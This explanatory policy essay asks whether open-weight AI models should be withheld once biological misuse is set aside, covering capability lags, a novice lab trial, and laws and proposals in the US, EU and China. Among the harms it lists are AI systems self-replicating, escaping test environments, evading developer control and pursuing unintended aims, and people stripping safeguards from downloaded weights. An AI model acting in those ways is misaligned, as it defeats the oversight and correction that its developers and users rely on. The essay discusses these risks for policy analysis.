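# The case for restricting open-weight AI models if biological misuse is set aside

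## Open-weight models and the assumption that biological uplift is small

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they are enough to run it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude from the American company Anthropic, keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service or chosen partners.

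AI companies disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Biological weapons have been a leading reason for withholding weights, whether by the developer's choice or because a rule requires it. If AI adds little to the danger of biological weapons, the case for withholding has to rest on other harms.

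### What the weights give a user

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, ban accounts, and change or retire the model. It can do none of this to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits to that person as privacy for sensitive data, a version of the model that stays the same, and the freedom to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. The paper also lists a drawback, that outsiders can monitor such a model poorly or not at all. Publication is also permanent because copies spread, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that licence terms do little to restrict them. It cites alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

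Downloaded model weights are easier to keep than to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that, in early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines from a cloud company is often more accessible, but the company can close the user's account. Smaller models are easier to run. Developers often train them on the outputs of a large model, a technique known as distillation, and some of the results run on a personal computer. An August 2025 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that frontier performance reaches consumer graphics cards within a year. A company or a government can therefore use a new open-weight model privately at once, while a person at home may have to wait some months for one of the same quality.

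Access to AI models ranges from fully closed to fully open. Some models never leave the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run trusted-access programmes, in which they vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, as The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Most well-known closed models are open to any customer through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Among models with public weights, Epoch AI separates those whose licences bar commercial use or restrict it in other ways, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, from those with unrestricted licences, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A fully open release would also include the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. Many releases that their developers call "open source" stop at the weights, which is why Özcan and colleagues prefer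 the narrower term "open-weight". Publishing the weights is the step that matters most for control over misuse, because a developer can reverse every step before it.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

By the newest general measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model had reached 368 by then.

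The lag between open-weight and closed models grows each day until someone publishes better open weights, so it depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Averaging over a longer period reduces this effect. Epoch AI found a mean lag of four months on its capabilities index for January to May 2026, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025. The figure rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed one, instead of just falling within the margin of error.

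These numbers probably understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best systems. The gap may also be widening. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for the leading closed model and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different Artificial Analysis index. It suggested that tighter American chip controls and stronger defences against distillation could extend Chinese developers' lag to nine months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap on cyber tasks alone at six to seven months already. Even with a nine-month lag, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model would appear in downloadable weights within a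 year.

### Biological weapons and the small-uplift assumption

Biological weapons led the case for withholding model weights because a pathogen that spreads from person to person goes on killing after the attacker has stopped. One incident could kill very many people, and vaccines, treatments and protective equipment can take years to develop and distribute. Open weights add to the danger because a developer who learns after publication that a model helps with such weapons cannot withdraw it. Closed developers acted on this worry before anyone had shown it to be justified. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

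The small-uplift assumption, made for the sake of argument, is that AI adds little to the risk of biological weapons. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of causing a given harm, compared with the tools that person already has. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time gives no uplift, however alarming its answer looks. The assumption covers both novices and trained scientists. It also covers models with and without safeguards, since a person who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

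Even a small biological uplift matters because an attack could kill so many people. In an invented example, if the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people is one in 10,000 without AI, and AI raises that chance by 40%, expected deaths rise by 400 a year. Whether that is small depends on what it is compared with. The assumption is that the real increase is too slight to justify withholding weights by itself, so it could still add to a case based mostly on other harms.

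The assumption covers living agents and the toxins that organisms produce, such as ricin and botulinum toxin. It covers chemical weapons only where a source treats them together with biological ones, as Bengio and colleagues do in a single chapter on biological and chemical risks. Public discussion often conflates the two. Several biosecurity specialists who spoke to The Irish Times mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in Tokyo in 1995, but the weapon in that attack was sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

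### The laboratory trial behind the assumption

One experiment gives a reason to consider the assumption that biological uplift is small. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

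The tasks followed the steps of reverse genetics, in which a scientist builds a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

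Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

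More detailed measures suggest that LLM access may have helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the LLM group than of the others reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLM access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran that analysis only because there were too few successes for the planned one, so it deserves less weight, though it is the better guide to the size of the effect.

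In terms of general ability, the trial gives a fair idea of what a novice could get from open-weight models in the spring of 2026. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model available to the trial's participants, scores 150. Later open-weight models are stronger, and a general index may miss differences in biology.

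Some experts reach a similar judgement without relying on the trial. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity risk fairly limited, according to a *New York Times* analysis relayed by enikos.gr in September 2026. He added that this could change as models built for biological research improve. Scientists have already used such models, which learn from genetic data instead of text, to generate the genomes of viable viruses unknown in nature. His view supports the assumption that uplift is small for today's chatbots but leaves the question open for specialised models.

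### The evidence against it

The trial's participants struggled partly because the LLMs were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, and that models from 2026 gave the correct answers. This weakens the most natural explanation of the trial's result, that novices failed because text cannot teach hands-on skill. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the problem has become smaller as models have improved. However, the analysis measured the accuracy of advice, and the trial gives reason not to infer laboratory success from good answers, because its LLMs had also done well on written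 biology tests.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) raise another challenge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the people without LLMs managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But a low skill barrier raises the danger with or without AI. It counts against the small-uplift assumption only if would-be attackers are held back by not knowing what to do, because a model can supply that knowledge.

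The assumption is weakest for people who already have training and equipment, a group the trial did not study. Experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent work in which AI sped up trained researchers. They also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted by CBS News, and some of the requests about pathogens appear to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr. This is evidence that capable groups are interested, but it does not show how much the model helped them. Neither the trial nor the study of its transcripts measured how much a 2026 model helps a trained team.

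### The reasons that remain

Other reasons for withholding weights do not depend on biology. Safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans) become much less effective once a user has the weights and can remove them. Criminals and governments can use downloaded models for cyberattacks. An AI system might copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help (autonomous replication). Models may pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend (misalignment), and people may become unable to correct a system or shut it down (loss of control). People also use AI to make sexual imagery of others without their consent and to commit fraud, sometimes with a cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues describe these last two harms as well documented but poorly counted. Each reason supports withholding weights only to the extent that there is marginal risk, the harm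 that releasing them adds to what would happen anyway with closed models, existing open models and other tools.

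## Restrictions proposed or adopted and the harms they name

Since 2024, governments, legislators and companies have proposed five kinds of restriction on powerful AI models, which affect open weights in different ways. A ban on publishing weights would make it an offence to put them online. Export licensing requires developers to get permission before sending technology abroad. Anyone in any country can download public weights, so an export rule that didn't exempt published models would in effect ban publishing them. Mandatory pre-release testing would require developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before releasing it. Laws that put duties or liability on developers leave publication legal, but require safety plans and incident reports or let the state sue. Limits on use apply to the people and companies that run a model, so they take effect only after its release.

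Most of these rules use a trigger, often the amount of computation used in training, to determine which models they cover. Some also have a harm threshold, the amount of damage, in deaths or money, at which the rule applies. The harm thresholds are especially informative under the small-uplift assumption because they show which other disasters lawmakers had in mind and how large those disasters had to be.

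### Banning publication

The US State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* (2024) from Gladstone AI, an American consultancy. The report recommended that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. It also recommended that Congress prohibit training above a computing limit that a new agency would set. It cited the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. Weaponisation included chemical weapons, cyberattacks and swarms of robots as well as biological weapons, so most of the argument does not depend on biology. Congress did not adopt the proposals.

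In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden directed the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to advise on models with public weights. The order addressed models that could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) also considered disinformation, sexual imagery of children, and nonconsensual sexual imagery of adults.

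NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide whether restrictions were needed, then or later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict weights only if the risks grew. The agency had considered biological weapons among the risks, which suggests that the other harms did not make a sufficient case in mid-2024 either. But it published its report a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and NTIA's advice never had legal force.

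### Duties and liability for developers

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to holding developers responsible for what others did with their weights. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers under the bill.

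SB 1047 listed four types of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or "at least five hundred million dollars ($500,000,000) of damage", from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

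The bill's cyberattack provision covered models that gave a human attacker precise instructions as well as models that carried out the attack themselves. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

Open-weight developers objected mainly to the bill's treatment of modified copies. The original developer stayed responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, unless that person had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to do it. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so a developer who published weights would have had to consider what the model could do without safeguards. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, but not other copies.

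Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing models they consider risky.

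SB 53 sets its harm threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
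- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out much of what people fear from open weights. A criminal who directs a downloaded model through an attack on a hospital is providing human oversight, so the attack falls outside the second entry. SB 1047 would have counted it if the damage was large enough. Theft includes theft by false pretences, so a fraud could qualify, but only if a model committed it on its own and took more than $1 billion in one incident. The single-incident rule also excludes diffuse harm, which is damage spread across many incidents that are each too small to reach the threshold.

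SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy, so a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that sells access. At present, the law probably covers none of the leading Chinese open-weight models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that no Chinese model released by October 20 was estimated to have crossed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25.

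New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but amendments brought it close to the California law. The June version forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed that prohibition and aligned the definitions with California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and it too covers open and closed models on the same terms.

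The European Union's AI Act applies at a lower threshold and partly exempts open models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, so weights released for research only do not qualify.

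The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The largest Chinese training runs in ChinaTalk's comparison exceeded this threshold. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on health, safety, security, rights and society, but sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

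The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties that the European Commission published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers who sign the code promise to make a model available only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer that keeps this promise could withhold a model's weights because of a dangerous result on cyber offence alone. European law therefore contains a possible reason for withholding weights that is unrelated to biology, although the developer makes the first judgement.

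### Testing before release

The United States has a voluntary system of pre-release testing, triggered only by a model's cyber abilities. President Trump signed the executive order that set it up on June 2, 2026. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The order tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and defends secret networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

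Developers of covered models may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lennett quotes the order as ruling out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Help with biological weapons plays no part in the designation, so setting biological misuse aside would not change which models the order covers.

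The order has had little direct effect on open weights. The White House has not published the framework for implementing it, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework lets companies submit closed models for review and does not restrict open models after release. Under that wording, an open-weight developer could still cooperate before release, though Axios describes open models as outside the framework. In July a senior official left open the possibility of further executive action on Chinese open-source models, according to Semafor.

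Amodei, writing for Anthropic in late July 2026, proposed compulsory testing for both open and closed models. All "sufficiently capable" models would be tested for cyber risks, biological risks and misalignment before release, while less capable ones, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He rejected a ban on open weights and argued that testing should establish whether they add to the danger. He also thought that testing would have to be global, with China taking part, to work.

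Amodei argued that attackers may gain more than defenders from widely available AI, and gave the example of a pandemic virus that a model helps to make quickly but that takes years to defend against. The small-uplift assumption removes that example but leaves his proposed tests for cyber risks and misalignment. He did not set a pass mark or say what should happen to a model that fails, so under his proposal a developer could find a serious danger and publish the weights anyway.

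In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticises the American framework for excluding open models and argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them. The usual objection is that nobody can recall published weights, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. This is a fair answer for casual users, but a weaker one for a criminal group or foreign government with its own machines, which needs to obtain only one copy. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the real difficulty, and hopes to address it through cooperation with China.

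### Export licences

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that ChinaTalk traces to the executive order of 2023. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. The Commerce Department was worried about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, foreign military use and mass surveillance, but judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most companies had to comply.

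China's proposal of October 16, 2026 goes further, because a developer could need a licence to publish weights. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry issued it as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies could not export prohibited technologies at all and would need a licence for restricted ones, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

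The entry on frontier models is in the restricted group. It covers weights, source code, architecture and methods that speed up training or use, for any model that meets one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- the model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

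The size condition has the clearest effect today. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in October, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and expected other developers to follow. The condition is well matched to the models China's developers build. They are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Such models need little computation for their size, so a limit on operations would miss them. Developers could avoid the size condition by building slightly smaller models, but the top-ten condition would be harder to avoid. It covers performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety and training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body.

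Separate entries in Announcement 48 deal with cyberattacks. AI that generates malicious code and evades defences would be a prohibited export if it met certain benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which defenders also use, would need a licence. *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, by Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists escaping from a test environment and self-replication among the abilities covered by the entry on prohibited exports, which makes the announcement one of the few official texts to mention autonomous replication directly.

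The Chinese ministry justified the AI controls without mentioning biology. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use such tools against critical systems, and wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Announcement 48 covers techniques that make pathogens more dangerous in a separate biomedical entry. ChinaTalk, however, reads the entry on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and those on cyber abilities and training data as mainly about state security. On that reading, the harms the ministry described explain the ban on attack tools better than they explain the controls on weights.

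Announcement 48 would make open publication easier than other exports but would not exempt all of it. Technology that is already public falls outside the AI controls. A new open release of a restricted model would qualify for "automatic" licensing, under which the ministry expects exports to go ahead as soon as the developer reports them. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology, and that the equivalent for goods usually takes ten working days. He expects the ministry to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but it would gain a means of delaying or blocking future ones. Akin lists automatic licensing only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish an attack tool from the prohibited list. Access through an app or an API would remain outside the controls.

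Only the interim registration rule is in force. Since October 16, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including those already under way. The rule already affects open releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relayed a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by October 22. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, but its report is evidence that registration has not stopped publication.

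The consultation closed on November 15, and the new catalogue entries still appear to be a draft. Shortly after it closed, a commentary in Global Times, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), described the consultation as finished and the measures as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, also calls them a proposal, but it treats the consultation as open, so it may have been written some weeks earlier. The draft has already had effects. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that leading Chinese developers have since released models with weaker offensive abilities.

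### Limits on who may use a model

American officials have repeatedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four plans from 2025:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence;
- an official advisory to discourage companies from using the models;
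- an executive order allowing American companies to host them only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- Commerce Department rules based on its powers over supply chains.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation stopped all four.

Restrictions on open models came up again in the summer of 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After technology companies objected, the administration dropped the plans for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

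The officials behind these plans worried about hidden backdoors, breaches of American companies' systems, and Chinese developers copying American models through distillation, concerns that had little to do with the harms the state laws list. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, saw the dispute as mostly about money and market power. Restricting use by Americans might protect them from a compromised model, but it would do little to prevent misuse because, as Amodei argued, attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

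### The harms other than biology

Cyberattacks are the non-biological harm these proposals name most often, followed by loss of control. None of the numerical harm thresholds covers nonconsensual sexual imagery, and they cover fraud only when a model commits it largely by itself and the loss reaches hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Instrument | Kind of restriction | Status in early December 2026 | Named harms that are not biological |
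|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI report (2024) | Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | Not adopted | Chemical weapons, cyberattacks, robot swarms, loss of control |
| NTIA report (July 2024) | None; advised monitoring | Advice only | Cyberattacks, nonconsensual sexual imagery, disinformation |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Duties and liability; no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed | Other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by models with limited oversight |
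| AI Diffusion Rule, US (January 2025) | Export licence for closed weights only | Rescinded May 2025 | Other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, foreign military use, mass surveillance |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (2024–2025) | Duties; partial exemption for open models below systemic risk | In force; the code is voluntary | Other weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
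| SB 53, California (2025) | Duties to publish plans and report incidents | In force | Other weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, amended 2026) | Duties to publish plans and report incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in SB 53 |
| US plans against Chinese open models (2025–2026) | Limits on use | Dropped for now | Backdoors, security breaches, copying by distillation |
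| US executive order and framework (June 2026) | Voluntary pre-release testing | In operation; does not restrict released open models | Cyberattacks |
| Anthropic proposal (July 2026) | Mandatory pre-release testing, open and closed | Proposal | Cyberattacks, misalignment |
| Announcement 48, China (October 2026) | Export ban or licence; easier licensing for open source | Draft; registration in force | Cyberattacks on critical systems, self-replication, loss of human control |

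## What a reason for withholding weights must show

Recent laws and proposals name many harms, but naming a harm does not show that developers should keep model weights private. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody wants to use. Criminals may get the same help from a closed model or from ordinary software. A rule may bind developers in one country while users download equivalent weights from another. An argument for withholding has to rule out all of these possibilities, and it needs five premises to do so:

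1. The model can do the harm.
2. Someone would use it to do the harm, or the model would do it by itself.
3. Publishing the weights adds to the harm.
4. The restriction would prevent a good part of that addition.
5. The harm prevented is worth more than the restriction costs.

All five premises must hold for each remaining reason, from removable safeguards to fraud. If one fails, that reason no longer supports withholding weights, although it may support other measures, such as stronger defences or prosecution.

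### Ability and intent

Developers can test a closed model with its safeguards in place, because customers will use it that way, but this test is too lenient for weights that anyone can modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it with further training. By that standard, an ability that is tolerable in a closed model could be too dangerous to publish. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, so Z.AI was recommending a stricter test for its own products.

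A model's abilities do no damage on their own, so the argument also needs a plausible attacker. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. Without that description, people can mistake a test on beginners for evidence about a government laboratory, or the other way round.

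Some attackers can also rely on other people's skill. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, after which ordinary users need only download the new version. More people can therefore misuse a model than can modify it. Evidence of whether they want to misuse it has to come from crime, terrorism and espionage. For a model that acts by itself, the equivalent evidence is how it behaves when nobody has told it to do harm.

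### Marginal risk

The third premise concerns marginal risk, a term that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made central to this debate. The paper defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. As with uplift, help that people can already get elsewhere adds little marginal risk.

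Kapoor and colleagues turned the definition into six steps. An analyst should:

- describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- estimate the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the defences that exist without open models;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

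"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different harm, and finds that six left out or only partly completed the steps needed to assess the added risk from open models. These gaps do not make the six studies wrong, but none of them can show by itself that open models increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low in early 2024, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They judged it considerable for nonconsensual sexual imagery, since people were already using open image models to depict specific victims. But these models could run on a phone or a laptop and were already in wide circulation, so Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping their spread was generally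 not feasible. A harm can therefore meet the third premise and fail the fourth. For this harm, they favoured action against versions tailored to making such imagery, and against its distribution.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies". This is wider than the 2024 definition because it is not limited to intentional misuse, so it can include a model that escapes control. Kapoor and colleagues mainly asked what open models as a group add to a world without them, whereas the 2026 definition counts earlier open models among the existing ones. A new release therefore poses marginal risk only if it adds to the risk that those models already pose.

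Even if an equally dangerous model is available, a new one may add to the risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied companies that allow themselves to weaken safeguards when a rival has done so. They found that misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. The first two seem likely to hold for a famous open-weight model that many cloud companies host. The third is doubtful, because attackers may be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

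### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large total. If, to use invented numbers, each new open-weight model raised the yearly harm from some crime by 5% over the previous level, ten releases would raise it by 63%, though no single release would look alarming. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that adding one minor risk to another indefinitely could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, and the 2026 edition repeats the warning about accumulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases by comparison with earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

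Competition makes the problem worse. A post from the newsletter The Real AI, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. A company can also make its addition look smaller by releasing models more often, in smaller steps. Williams and colleagues add that the least careful company can set the standard for everyone, since its release becomes the baseline for the others. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, directly or indirectly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

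A common reply is to keep the baseline fixed, so that small increases in risk add up in the comparison. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate comparisons with a world that has no modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. They ask developers to say which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for releasing open weights.

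Another reply is that the additions may not simply accumulate, because society adapts between releases. Tse and colleagues define a threshold by comparing the exposure a release creates with the harm society can absorb. If companies repair software faster or banks get better at spotting fraud, the same model does less damage a year later. Open weights can help by giving defenders models they can adapt and run themselves. But Tse and colleagues make this conditional on defences improving faster than attackers gain new abilities, and whether that happens may differ from one harm to another.

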